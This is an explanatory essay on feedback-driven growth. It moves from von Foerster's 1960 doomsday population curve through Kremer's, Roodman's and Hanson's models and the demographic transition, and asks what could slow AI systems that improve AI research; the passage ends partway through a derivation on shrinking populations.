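# What ended past self-reinforcing growth, and what could slow AI that improves AI

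## Feedback loops, the growth they produce, and what counts as a brake

Self-reinforcing growth is growth in which the thing that grows helps to produce more of itself. Human population grew this way for much of history, because more people had more ideas about how to produce food, and more food kept more people alive. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois extrapolated this pattern in *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960). They fitted a curve to estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen in Alice Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026). That day has now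 passed, with world population at about 8.3 billion (TechSpot, *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month*, 2026).

Population could never have become infinite in 2026, but the failure of the curve that predicted it matters because the curve had described the past well, and then population growth turned down within a decade. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, according to Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. Roodman suggests reading an infinity in a model as a sign that some factor the modeller could once neglect has begun to matter. For population, Cohen's explanation is that people chose to have fewer children. Economists and AI researchers now use nearly the same equation for AI systems that help to build better AI systems, and they may also be leaving out something important. Alexander (2019) argues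 in *1960* that slower population growth cancelled the old loop, and that AI might revive it by turning money into researchers.

### The growth equation

A feedback loop is a process whose output returns as an input. A microphone too close to its own loudspeaker is a familiar case, since each burst of sound goes back in and comes out louder. A short equation covers many such loops:

dA/dt = kA^p

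Here A is the quantity that grows, dA/dt is how much it gains per unit of time, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The growth exponent, p, sets how strongly the size of A affects its own increase. At p = 1 the gain is proportional to A, so growth is exponential, with the same percentage increase every year and a constant doubling time. The percentage rate falls as A gets bigger if p is below 1 and rises if p is above 1. When p is above 1 the growth is called hyperbolic, and A would reach infinity at a finite date.

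Suppose A starts at 1 and initially grows at 10 percent a year, so k = 0.1. The table shows A over time for p = 1 and p = 2.

| A reaches | Years from start, p = 1 | Length of last doubling | Years from start, p = 2 | Length of last doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6.9 | 6.9 years | 5.0 | 5.0 years |
| 4 | 13.9 | 6.9 years | 7.5 | 2.5 years |
| 8 | 20.8 | 6.9 years | 8.75 | 1.25 years |
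| 16 | 27.7 | 6.9 years | 9.4 | 0.6 years |
| 1,024 | 69.3 | 6.9 years | 9.99 | under 4 days |

The two look alike at first. With p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit within ten years. The exponent that von Foerster and colleagues found for world population comes to about 2.

Growth can be super-exponential, meaning that its percentage rate keeps rising, without being hyperbolic, meaning that the quantity would become infinite by a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of a quantity that grows 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If that pattern continued, the quantity would still be finite on every future date. So a few periods of rising growth rates don't show that a process is hyperbolic.

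Whether progress looks exponential also depends on the scale. Ord points out that chess programs have improved at a roughly steady pace in Elo points, the usual rating. Elo is the logarithm of an underlying measure of playing strength, and on that measure the programs have improved exponentially. Claims that AI progress is "exponential" or "slowing" therefore mean little unless A is defined.

### How AI research feeds back on itself

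Developers train an AI model by running a large computation over text and other data, which gradually adjusts the numbers inside the model until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model, whether to answer a question or to write a program. Between major training runs, researchers run experiments, many of them smaller training runs, to find out which changes are worth adopting. All three activities use the same scarce resource, time on specialised chips, which people in the field call compute.

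Much of the research aims to get more out of each unit of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so halving the compute needed doubles efficiency. As a rough indication of the pace, it reports that training a model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, took about 700 times less compute by 2026, a gain of roughly two and a half times a year.

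When researchers find a more efficient way to train models, the next training run produces a more capable model on the same chips. That model writes code for the laboratory, suggests and runs experiments, and helps interpret the results, so the next improvement in efficiency arrives sooner than it otherwise would. This feedback loop can also work without any gain in intelligence. If a model needs less computation to run, the laboratory can run more copies of it on the same chips, and so has more AI researchers.

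Parts of this are already happening. Ord lists AI systems that found better methods for training neural networks, designed a faster way to multiply matrices (which takes up most of a model's computation) and helped write the code for new AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months.

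But fast progress alone doesn't show that the loop is strong, because companies have also been adding inputs from outside it. Training compute for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and the leading laboratories have been doubling or tripling their staff each year. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether progress would keep accelerating if those outside inputs stopped growing.

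### Elasticity and the strength of a loop

Elasticities measure how strongly each step in a feedback loop affects the next. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and the other inputs stay the same. If 1 percent more researchers produce 0.6 percent more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries to researchers is 0.6.

The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1 percent gain in efficiency lets a laboratory run 1 percent more AI researchers. Humans and experiments also contribute to research, so 1 percent more AI researchers adds only 0.5 percent to total research effort. Because researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work, 1 percent more effort speeds up the discovery of new efficiency gains by only 0.8 percent. The strength of the loop is then 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

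Efficiency also affects its own growth more directly. Researchers build new methods on existing ones, but past successes also use up the easy ideas. Suppose these effects together have an elasticity of 0.5. The strengths of separate loops add up, so the total here is 0.9.

That total is the exponent p in the growth equation. At 0.9, the percentage growth rate falls over time unless someone keeps adding chips or people. If AI takes over all of the research, the middle link rises from 0.5 to 1, which raises the loop's strength to 0.8 and the total to 1.3. Growth then accelerates without outside help. The acceleration comes from AI doing a larger share of the work, with no change in its raw ability to make discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues very roughly estimated in September 2026 that the real loop was below the threshold but strengthening.

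Because a loop's strength is the product of the strengths of its links, a single weak link can hold down a loop whose other links are all strong. Impressive figures for one step, such as lines of code written per engineer, are therefore weak evidence about the whole loop.

### Five ways a loop slows

Elasticities can change as A grows. Cunningham and colleagues think there will likely be growth spurts, in which a loop passes the threshold for a while and then falls back below it.

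The simplest way for a feedback loop to stop is for one link to break, because a single zero among the elasticities makes their product zero. In the population loop, more food might stop leading to more children. In AI, a company might stop using its models to build their successors, or new models might improve only at things that don't help research. Growth from other sources can still continue. Roodman gives the example of Robert Solow's standard model of the economy, in which output doesn't feed back into technology. Technology improves at a constant rate for reasons outside the model, and the economy settles into steady exponential growth.

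Returns can also diminish while every link stays intact, because people find the easy improvements early. A still grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is one half and A starts as it did in the table, the first doubling takes 8.3 years, the next 11.7 and the one after that 16.6.

A bottleneck is a scarce input that limits output because abundant inputs can't replace it. Suppose a computation has two steps of 50 hours each, and AI can speed up only one of them. Making that step ten times faster cuts the total from 100 hours to 55, and making it instantaneous cuts the total to 50. Cunningham and colleagues use this kind of calculation to show that the elasticity of overall efficiency with respect to the improving part falls towards zero as the other part takes up more of the total. In AI research, the scarce input could be human judgement, chips for experiments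 or good data. Unlike a shortage of easy ideas, this kind of bottleneck may be eased by spending. Better models bring in revenue that companies can spend on chips and data, which creates another feedback loop, though a slower one than the loop through software.

The growth equation also assumes that each gain feeds back instantly. Real AI systems improve in steps, and Ord's main argument concerns the generation time, which is how long one trip round the loop takes. If that time has a minimum, only a finite number of steps fit in before any given date, so A cannot reach infinity however large the steps are. A can still become enormous. If it starts at 1 and gains A² at each yearly step, it reaches 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million in five years. The minimum has a milder effect when each step adds a fixed percentage. Growth speeds up while the steps are getting shorter, then becomes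 a fast exponential once they reach their minimum length. For example, a 10 percent gain per step means 10 percent a year with yearly steps and about 214 percent a year with monthly ones.

Lastly, A may approach a ceiling. Biologists use the logistic equation, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, for populations such as fruit flies in a milk bottle. While A is small, the second term is negligible and growth looks exponential. When A reaches half of the ceiling K, the relative growth rate has fallen by half, and at K it is zero. Some ceilings in AI are close. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at best double its speed. Others may be very far off. Ord notes that even the best possible neural network might fall well short of what some other design could do with the same compute, so an AI system could stop improving long before it reached any limit on intelligence itself. But if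 the ceiling is many orders of magnitude above today's systems, growth could still follow a hyperbola most of the way there.

### Slower growth, stopped growth and where a brake comes from

A brake is anything that lowers the growth rate a feedback loop would otherwise reach. Growth can therefore still speed up under a brake, though less than it would without one. It can also slow a great deal without stopping. For example, world population has more than doubled since the late 1960s, even though its percentage growth rate has been falling over that period.

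A ceiling on A ends its growth, but a minimum generation time does not, nor do diminishing returns of the kind in the example above. A bottleneck may end growth or only slow it, depending on where in the loop it occurs. The 50-hour step caps efficiency itself, whereas a shortage of chips for experiments would limit how fast researchers can raise efficiency without capping its eventual level. Ord thinks it plausible that several limits would take effect in turn: accelerating growth as AI takes over research and generation times shrink, then a fast exponential, then a plateau.

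A brake is endogenous if the growth itself causes it, and exogenous if it would have come anyway. Roodman added an endogenous brake to a simulated economy by including natural resources that production uses up. Output still accelerated at first, but then collapsed as the resources ran down. A war over an unrelated dispute would be exogenous. The distinction matters for forecasting because an endogenous brake tends to tighten as growth continues, and forecasters can look for it by studying the feedback loop, while an exogenous one may arrive at any stage and later lift. Some brakes could be of either kind, such as a law limiting data centres, which is endogenous if the AI boom provoked it.

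Von Foerster and colleagues thought that the brake on population would have to be deliberate. They imagined a control, the "peoplo-stat", that would cut the birth rate to about half and the average family to just above two children. Rocha (2026), who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, thinks its serious purpose was to urge humanity to limit population growth before finite resources did, as he explains in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation*. Birth rates then fell. If they fell because growth had made people richer and their children more likely to survive, the brake was endogenous, and the loop between people and ideas had helped to end its own acceleration.

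## The loop between population and technology, and the evidence for it

Von Foerster and colleagues had a curve that matched world population, but no economic explanation for the match. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer supplied one by combining two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that when people can produce more food, their numbers grow until they are no better off than before. The second is that a larger population has more inventors, and everyone in it can use what any of them invents. Inventing the plough, for example, takes the same effort whether a thousand people use it or a million.

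### Kremer's model

Output, Y, depends on technology A, population N and land T:

Y = A × N^α × T^(1−α)

The number α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much extra workers add. Land is fixed, so T can be set to 1. Dividing by N gives income per person:

y = A × N^(α−1)

Because α is below 1, more people on the same land means less output per person. Kremer thinks a third is a generous estimate of land's share of output, 1−α. If it is a third, doubling the population without improving technology cuts income per person by about 21 percent.

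Malthus's assumption comes next. Population grows when income is above some subsistence level, ȳ, and shrinks when income is below it. If the adjustment is quick, income stays at ȳ and population is whatever the technology can support:

N = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

With land's share at a third, the exponent is 3, so a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually supports about 3 percent more people at the same income per person.

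Kremer then assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are, and that each invention improves technology by a given percentage. If g is research productivity per person, technology's growth rate is

(dA/dt)/A = gN

Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology in percentage terms, so its growth rate is gN/(1−α). Multiplying by N gives

dN/dt = [g/(1−α)] × N²

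This is the growth equation with an exponent of 2, almost exactly what von Foerster and colleagues found by fitting a curve.

In the model, population can head for infinity on a fixed amount of land because technology multiplies what the land yields, and the research equation puts no limit on technology. The equation assumes that ideas never get harder to find, so an inventor improves technology by the same percentage however advanced it already is. Fixed land does still hold growth back. Without that constraint, α would be 1 and extra people would not lower anyone's income.

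That assumption is stronger than the result requires. Kremer also considers a more general research equation from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = g × N^ψ × A^φ

Here φ describes how existing technology affects the search for more. The simple model has φ = 1. At φ = 0, each invention adds a fixed amount, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. The other exponent, ψ, is below 1 if inventors duplicate each other's work and above 1 if they help each other. Population's growth rate is now proportional to N raised to the power ψ − (1−φ)(1−α). With φ at 0, ψ at 1 and land's share (1−α) at a third, that power is two thirds, and growth is still hyperbolic. φ would have to fall to −2 before growth stopped accelerating. Growth can keep accelerating even if ideas get much harder to find, because every 1 percent gain in technology brings 3 percent more potential inventors.

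### Growth rates and separated regions

If the model is right, population should grow faster when it is larger. There should be no such relationship if technology improves independently of population. Kremer took estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990 and compared the growth rate in each of 37 periods with the population at its start. Growth was about half a percentage point per year higher for each additional billion people. The fitted line also passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model predicts. Population accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates, or 62 percent when Kremer gave longer periods more weight.

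Population growth averaged less than 0.00073 percent a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, 0.037 percent from then to the year 1, and 0.073 percent from the year 1 to 1600. In the 1960s it was 2.0 percent. Growth did not rise steadily between these dates. The Mongol conquests, the Black Death, the Thirty Years' War and the fall of the Ming dynasty all pushed it well below the trend.

Two quantities that both rose sharply in modern times will correlate whether or not one causes the other. Kremer points out that few other variables fit the pattern, because population growth rose at an ever faster pace and most economic variables didn't. But a third factor could still have sped up both technology and population.

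His other test avoids this problem by comparing places. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several inhabited regions, which then had almost no contact with each other until about 1500. If people were spread evenly when the regions separated, the largest regions started with the most people and should have ended up with the best technology and the densest populations.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 |
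| --- | --- | --- |
| Old World | 83.98 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.43 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.69 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. The Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that chance alone would put the five regions in order of size once in 120 times.

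Five regions is a small sample, and size may matter for other reasons. For instance, a larger landmass is likely to have more plants and animals worth domesticating. The simple model also gets the amounts wrong. When Kremer set its one free constant to match the Old World, it predicted about 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, a sixth of the estimate in the table. The regional comparison is still better evidence of cause than the time series, because geography fixed the sizes of the regions long before their technologies diverged, and because the comparison ends before the Industrial Revolution.

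### The von Foerster curve after 1960

The formula that von Foerster and colleagues fitted to 24 population estimates was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the formula nearly amounts to dividing 179 billion by the number of years left until late 2026. The table compares it with the population figures in Kremer's paper and with more recent ones.

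| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Annual growth, formula | Annual growth, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1900 | 1.48 | 1.63 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | 2.7% | 1.8% (1980s) |
| 2020 | 26.6 | just under 8 | 14% | about 1% |

In 1960 population was slightly ahead of the formula and growing faster than it required, so the fit did not show that growth was about to slow. The growth rate peaked in 1968, but population was still above the curve in 1990, because a change in the growth rate takes decades to show up clearly in the level. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) fitted a similar curve to data up to 2023 and found that population departed from it only after 2000. The growth rate of a self-reinforcing process therefore gives earlier warning of a slowdown than its level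 does.

### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman modelled gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) rather than population, from 10,000 BC to 2019. In the model, the growth rate depends on output raised to some power, and random shocks carry over into later growth. Roodman puts that power at about 0.55 in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a 2020 essay by the researcher Ben Garfinkel. The growth exponent is therefore about 1.55, and each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half.

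Roodman ran the model 10,000 times from its starting point, and actual history stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the results. When he started the runs from 2019 instead, the median run reached infinite output in 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. The chance of never reaching it was one in 10^69, but that figure doesn't account for the possibility that the model is wrong.

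The model also did not predict output over the last two centuries well. When Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its predictions. Similar tests put output in 1870 and 1913 above the 90th percentile. But all four readings since 1990 were low relative to the predictions.

Recent growth has fallen well short of the underlying curve. The curve, which has a power of 0.55 and reaches infinity in 2047, implies growth of about 6.5 percent in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7 percent a year. If the curve keeps its shape but restarts from that observed rate, it reaches infinity in the late 2060s. If it restarts from 2 percent, which is closer to recent growth in rich countries, it reaches infinity in about 2110. The forecast date depends heavily on whether the slow growth of recent decades is a temporary dip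 below the trend or a sign that the trend has ended.

There is good reason to think the loop between population and technology has ended. In the economic models behind Roodman's curve, a richer world invests in more of everything that produces output, including people. But families in rich countries began having fewer children in the late nineteenth century, even as their incomes rose, so extra output no longer brings more inventors. AI might restore that connection, but a curve fitted to past output cannot show when, because it assumes the connection never broke.

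### Hanson's growth modes

Fitting a hyperbola to history assumes that growth accelerated continuously. The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) instead describes a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the last. Hanson fitted two versions of this model to estimates of world product going back two million years. One adds up four exponentials, and the other blends three, with an extra parameter for how sudden each transition was.

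| Mode | Doubling time, four added | Doubling time, three blended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The unnamed mode has no obvious counterpart in history. Hanson thinks it is there to smooth a transition from farming to industry that would otherwise be too abrupt, so he prefers the blended version.

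In Hanson's interpretation, a new way of producing things starts as a tiny part of the economy and grows at its own fast rate for a long time before it noticeably affects the total. For example, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double. Growth in the whole economy speeds up once the new sector makes up most of it.

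The average error was 1.8 percent for the four exponentials and 1.7 percent for the blended version, against 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. This comparison favors the exponentials, because each version has eight adjustable numbers while a simple hyperbola has two or three, and more adjustable numbers nearly always give a closer fit. The blended version also implied that the world economy was partway through a slow transition to doubling every 6.3 years, but the most recent doubling in Roodman's figures took 19 years.

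Growth could still speed up sharply even if past growth was a series of growth modes rather than a hyperbola. Hanson reasoned that if another mode arrives and speeds growth up by as much as earlier ones did, the economy would double every one to three weeks. That estimate is based on three past jumps, one of them from the evolution of animal brains to the spread of human hunters.

### How much of the history is guesswork

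Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BC to 1900 come from the *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones (1978). In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, the economic historian Timothy Guinnane (2021) concluded that most of their figures for individual countries before 1500 are little more than guesses. For Burma, McEvedy and Jones cite no evidence earlier than a count of houses in 1783, but their estimates go back to 400 BC. They gave Afghanistan half the population of Iran in every year before 1900. They also defended their world total for the year 1 partly because it fitted the smoothly rising curve they expected.

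A population estimate chosen to fit a curve can't be used to test that curve. Kremer saw this risk, but argued that if McEvedy and Jones had filled gaps by assuming constant exponential growth, they would have hidden an acceleration rather than created one. He also showed that three other sets of estimates gave similar results, but the four sets are not independent. Guinnane notes that McEvedy and Jones matched their world totals to earlier ones largely on purpose. Later databases, including the one Yakovenko used for the period before 1800, borrowed from McEvedy and Jones.

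Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. In Kremer's table, population rises from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so average growth increases from about 0.04 percent a year in the first period to 0.06 percent in the second. If the figure for the year 1 were 50 percent larger, growth would have slowed slightly. The demographer John Durand's estimate for that year, which Kremer prints in an appendix, is larger still, at 300 million. So it is unclear whether growth accelerated at all between the spread of farming and 1500.

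Better data wouldn't settle everything, because hyperbolas are too easy to fit. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, fitted three separate hyperbolas, covering 10,000 to 500 BC, AD 500 to 1200 and AD 1400 to 1950. Between the first two, the growth rate fell from about 0.25 to 0.06 percent a year even though there were more people. A single loop of constant strength cannot produce that drop. Yakovenko divided the same millennia differently, into exponential growth until 3000 BC, a gentle acceleration until about 1700, and a hyperbola only after that.

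They also disagree about the Industrial Revolution. Yakovenko finds that population began to grow about four times as fast around 1700 and credits early industry and fossil fuels, while Nielsen finds that industry made no difference. Both report good fits, but over a limited period a hyperbola can resemble many other kinds of acceleration. A good fit to one episode is therefore weak evidence that the same feedback loop operated throughout.

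### If growth was not strictly hyperbolic

Garfinkel concludes that a single acceleration in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbola does. Roodman replies that Garfinkel's essay mostly tests too narrow a claim. Kremer's simple model needs a growth exponent of exactly 2, but any exponent above 1 gives growth that keeps accelerating. Roodman accepts that the acceleration may have come in bursts, and gives significant weight to the possibility that all of them are over. In the discussion below Garfinkel's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that the most reliable data begin around 1500 and show growth speeding up over several centuries, which a few steady exponentials fit badly.

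Some of the acceleration remains under any plausible correction to the data. If population rose from ten thousand to ten million over the 190,000 years before farming, it grew by less than 0.004 percent a year on average. Growth in the farming era was roughly ten times that, and in the 1960s it was about 500 times that. Errors of a factor of two or three in the early figures don't change this pattern, though they make it impossible to tell a smooth acceleration from a couple of jumps.

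The case for the feedback loop is weaker but doesn't depend on a perfect hyperbola. It rests on people being able to share ideas without using them up, on the evidence from the separated regions, and on the long-run tendency for growth to be faster when there were more people. None of this shows that the loop was the only cause. Science, fossil fuels and better institutions could each have raised the number of useful inventions per person, and one or more of them probably did around the Industrial Revolution. The dates when the fitted curves reach infinity deserve much less trust, because the same type of curve gave 2026 for von Foerster and colleagues, 2004 for Hanson and 2047 for Roodman.

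In Kremer's general model, the loop could also drive accelerating growth for thousands of years and then stop doing so, with no change in how people make discoveries. He looked for values of φ and ψ that matched both the long acceleration and the steady growth of modern economies, and found φ = 0.4 and ψ = 1.2. With those values, population growth accelerates for as long as better technology leads to more people. If population instead grows by 1 percent a year regardless of technology, technology settles into improving by 2 percent a year. If population stops growing, technology keeps improving, but at a falling rate.

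## How the demographic transition broke the loop

The loop between population and technology depended on people using extra output to raise more children. Over the past two centuries, people in one country after another stopped doing so. Demographers call this change the demographic transition. Death rates fall first, birth rates follow decades later, and the population grows rapidly in between.

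Before the transition, births and deaths were both high and nearly cancelled out. *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023), from the statistics website Our World in Data, estimates that world population grew by only 0.04 percent a year up to 1700, because so many children died. Our World in Data's *Demographic transition* uses Sweden, which has some of the best records of the change, as a case study. Before 1800, more than 20 percent of Swedish babies died in their first year, and 20 percent of the survivors died before age ten. The death rate began to fall around 1800 as health and living standards improved, but the birth rate stayed the same until the 1860s. In England and Wales, a gap between births and deaths opened after 1750 and began to close only around the 1870s.

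The world as a whole went through the same sequence later and faster. Women had an average of five children until 1965, according to Our World in Data's *The global decline of the fertility rate*. The average fell to 3.31 in 1990 and 2.25 in 2024. In 2025, 132 million babies were born and 63 million people died, or about 16 births and 8 deaths per thousand people. Births exceeded deaths by about 8 per thousand, down from about 21 per thousand in the early 1960s.

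### The peak in growth and the peak in numbers

World population grew fastest between 1962 and 1965, averaging 2.1 percent a year, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2022*. But Our World in Data, using later UN figures, puts the peak at 2.2 percent in 1964, and Roodman dated it to 1968. In 2020, growth fell below 1 percent for the first time since 1950.

The world's population is still rising. The UN's newest projections, in *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), show it peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then slipping to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN gives an 80 percent chance that the peak will come this century, up from about 30 percent in its 2013 projections, largely because fertility had fallen further than expected in some of the largest countries, particularly China. The next edition will not appear until 2027, partly because of cuts in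 foreign aid, according to *World Population Day 2026 offers little cheer* (2026), an article by the campaign group The Overpopulation Project.

The two peaks are more than a century apart because past growth left the world with so many young people. The number of women of childbearing age will probably keep rising until the late 2050s, so total births stay high even as each woman has fewer children. The United Nations attributes 79 percent of the population growth it expects by 2054 to this age structure.

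### Why people had fewer children

Parents who want a certain number of children to reach adulthood need fewer births when more children survive. The order of events fits this explanation, because deaths fell before births did in countries with very different cultures and religions. The long delays fit it less well. In Sweden, births fell about sixty years after deaths did.

Lower child mortality also can't explain the broken loop by itself. Suppose every couple wants three surviving children and has four or five to be safe. When childhood becomes safer, couples can stop at three. Births fall, but if each couple still ends up with three surviving children, the population grows about as fast as before. World population growth more than halved, so parents must also have ended up with fewer surviving children. Safer childhoods could still explain some of that, because parents who had extra children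 as insurance would often have ended up with more than they wanted. But the effect is limited. In Niger, women had six children on average in 2023, of whom about five could expect to reach adulthood, according to Our World in Data's *Fertility Rate*. If no children died, couples there could have one fewer and still raise five.

Another explanation is that technology made schooling more valuable. In a model of long-run growth by the economists Oded Galor and David Weil, faster technological change raises the reward for education, and parents respond by having fewer children and educating each of them more. This would explain why parents who can afford more children have fewer, which Malthus's theory can't. Children also became more expensive because on a farm they had done useful work from a young age, whereas a child at school costs money and earns none.

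Rising wages for women have a similar effect. A mother who stops working to raise a child gives up her pay, so each child costs more as her pay rises. Higher household income has the opposite effect, since it makes children more affordable. Kremer cites earlier work by Galor and Weil on why the first effect can be larger: if women's pay rises relative to men's, the cost of a child rises faster than the couple's income. There is some evidence that the cost of time matters in countries where fertility is already low. The United Nations thinks that unequal housework and poor childcare may keep couples there from having as many children as they want.

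Contraception made it easier for people to have small families, but it explains less about why they wanted them. Birth rates in Sweden and England began to fall nearly a century before the contraceptive pill. Long before that, northern Europeans had smaller families partly because they married late. Still, births tend to fall later or more slowly where access to family planning is poor. The Overpopulation Project reports an estimate that US aid cuts to a single provider, MSI, could lead to 2.6 million extra births between 2025 and 2028, about half a percent of world births in that period.

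Finally, people may have wanted smaller families because those around them had smaller families. Such norms could spread to countries that have not yet become rich, and income alone is a poor guide to fertility today. China averages about one birth per woman, while the richer United States, Britain and France average about 1.5 to 1.6, according to Our World in Data's *Which countries have fertility rates above or below the “replacement level”?*. However, China is a poor test because its government restricted births for decades. The transition has happened under many cultures and religions, which suggests that new norms accompanied economic change more than they replaced it as a cause.

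These causes are hard to separate, because schooling, women's wages, child survival and access to contraception tend to improve together. For the feedback loop, it matters more that growth itself caused most of these improvements. Richer and more technically advanced societies have healthier children, more schooling and better-paid women. The slowdown in population growth therefore came largely from within the loop, although family planning programmes and norms copied from abroad probably brought it on sooner in some places. Scarce food or land is a less likely cause, since it would have raised death rates and lowered incomes, whereas death rates fell and incomes rose.

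### How extra output stopped becoming extra people

Kremer's simple model holds income per person constant. In his fuller version, income varies and the population growth rate depends on it. The population shrinks when people are very poor. Its growth rate rises with income up to a level he calls y*, then falls at higher incomes. Kremer based this pattern on studies that found population growth rising with income for most of history, and fertility falling with income in recent times.

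If land's share of output is a third, population has to grow three times as fast as technology to hold income constant. At the world's peak rate of 2.1 percent a year, population growth could offset technological progress of 0.7 percent a year. Any faster progress made people richer. In Kremer's model, progress must eventually exceed what population growth can offset, because a larger population keeps speeding up technology, while population growth can't go above its rate at y*.

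Once income passes y*, further increases in income slow population growth. Extra people then absorb less of each improvement in technology, so income per person rises faster, which slows population growth further. For example, if technology improves by 2 percent a year, a fall in annual population growth from 2.1 to 0.9 percent raises annual growth in income per person from 1.3 to 1.7 percent.

Better technology still raises output after the transition, and a larger population can still produce more ideas. But above y*, better technology makes people richer and slows population growth instead of speeding it up. Kremer concludes that higher incomes have kept population growth below its earlier trend since 1970, whereas earlier shortfalls came from wars, epidemics and tyranny.

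### Population growth never reached its biological limit

English history shows the old link between output and population before it weakened. Alexander recounts that plagues kept the population down after 1348 and incomes rose. When the population recovered between about 1450 and 1550, incomes fell again. From about 1650, population and income began to grow together. Paul Christiano, whose ideas Alexander's post draws on, suggests that technology had started to improve faster than the population could grow.

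People are biologically able to multiply much faster than the world's population ever did. Population growth in sub-Saharan Africa peaked at 3 percent a year in 1978 and stayed above 2.8 percent through the 1980s, according to the United Nations. Many children there still died, so the maximum must be higher. If an average of eight children per woman survived and generations were 28 years apart, each woman would have about 3.9 surviving daughters, and the population would grow by about 5 percent a year, more than twice the world's actual peak. The number of children people chose to have and the number who survived kept population growth below technological progress.

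If people had kept having as many children as technology could support, biological limits on reproduction would eventually have ended hyperbolic growth. In von Foerster's formula, population grows by 3 percent a year by 1994 and 5 percent by about 2007. If 5 percent were the limit, the growth rate would then have stopped rising, but population would still have doubled every 14 years. The demographic transition slowed growth about four decades earlier, and far more sharply than this limit would have.

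### Why incomes kept growing

Growth in income per person did not slow along with population growth. Kremer reports that it rose from 0.5 to 2 percent a year during the nineteenth century and certainly did not exceed 3.5 percent in the twentieth. Alexander describes economic growth since about 1960 as a steady 2 percent or so. That is roughly exponential growth, even though slower population growth should have slowed the growth in new ideas.

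Part of the explanation is that discoveries depend on the number of researchers, and a society can raise that number without having more children. Alexander notes that a growing share of people in advanced countries have gone into research. If the population grows by 0.5 percent a year and the share doing research grows by 2 percent a year, the number of researchers grows by about 2.5 percent a year. Better education has a similar effect, because it prepares more people for research and helps everyone else use what researchers discover. With the values Kremer chose to match modern economies, even 1 percent more researchers each year is enough for technology to improve by 2 percent a year.

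China and other historically poor countries have also added to world growth by adopting technologies that already existed. Roodman points out that this can continue only until they catch up with richer countries.

None of these sources of growth can last forever. The share of people doing research can't exceed 100 percent and will probably stop well short of that. Years of schooling can't keep rising without using up people's working lives. But there may still be a lot of room for growth, since much of the world's population lives in countries that do little research.

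### What happens if population shrinks

Once those shares stop rising, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. Charles Jones argues that growth then fades if the population shrinks. His argument follows from the research equation that Kremer borrowed from him, dA/dt = g × N^ψ × A^φ. A constant population could still improve technology without limit, but a shrinking one has fewer inventors in each generation, and all its future generations together can add only a finite amount to technology.

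Suppose that technology is improving at a rate a when the population begins to shrink at a constant rate m, and that the share of people in research stays the same. The equation then puts an upper limit on technology:

highest level / starting level = [1 + (1−φ)a/(ψm)]^(1/(1−φ))

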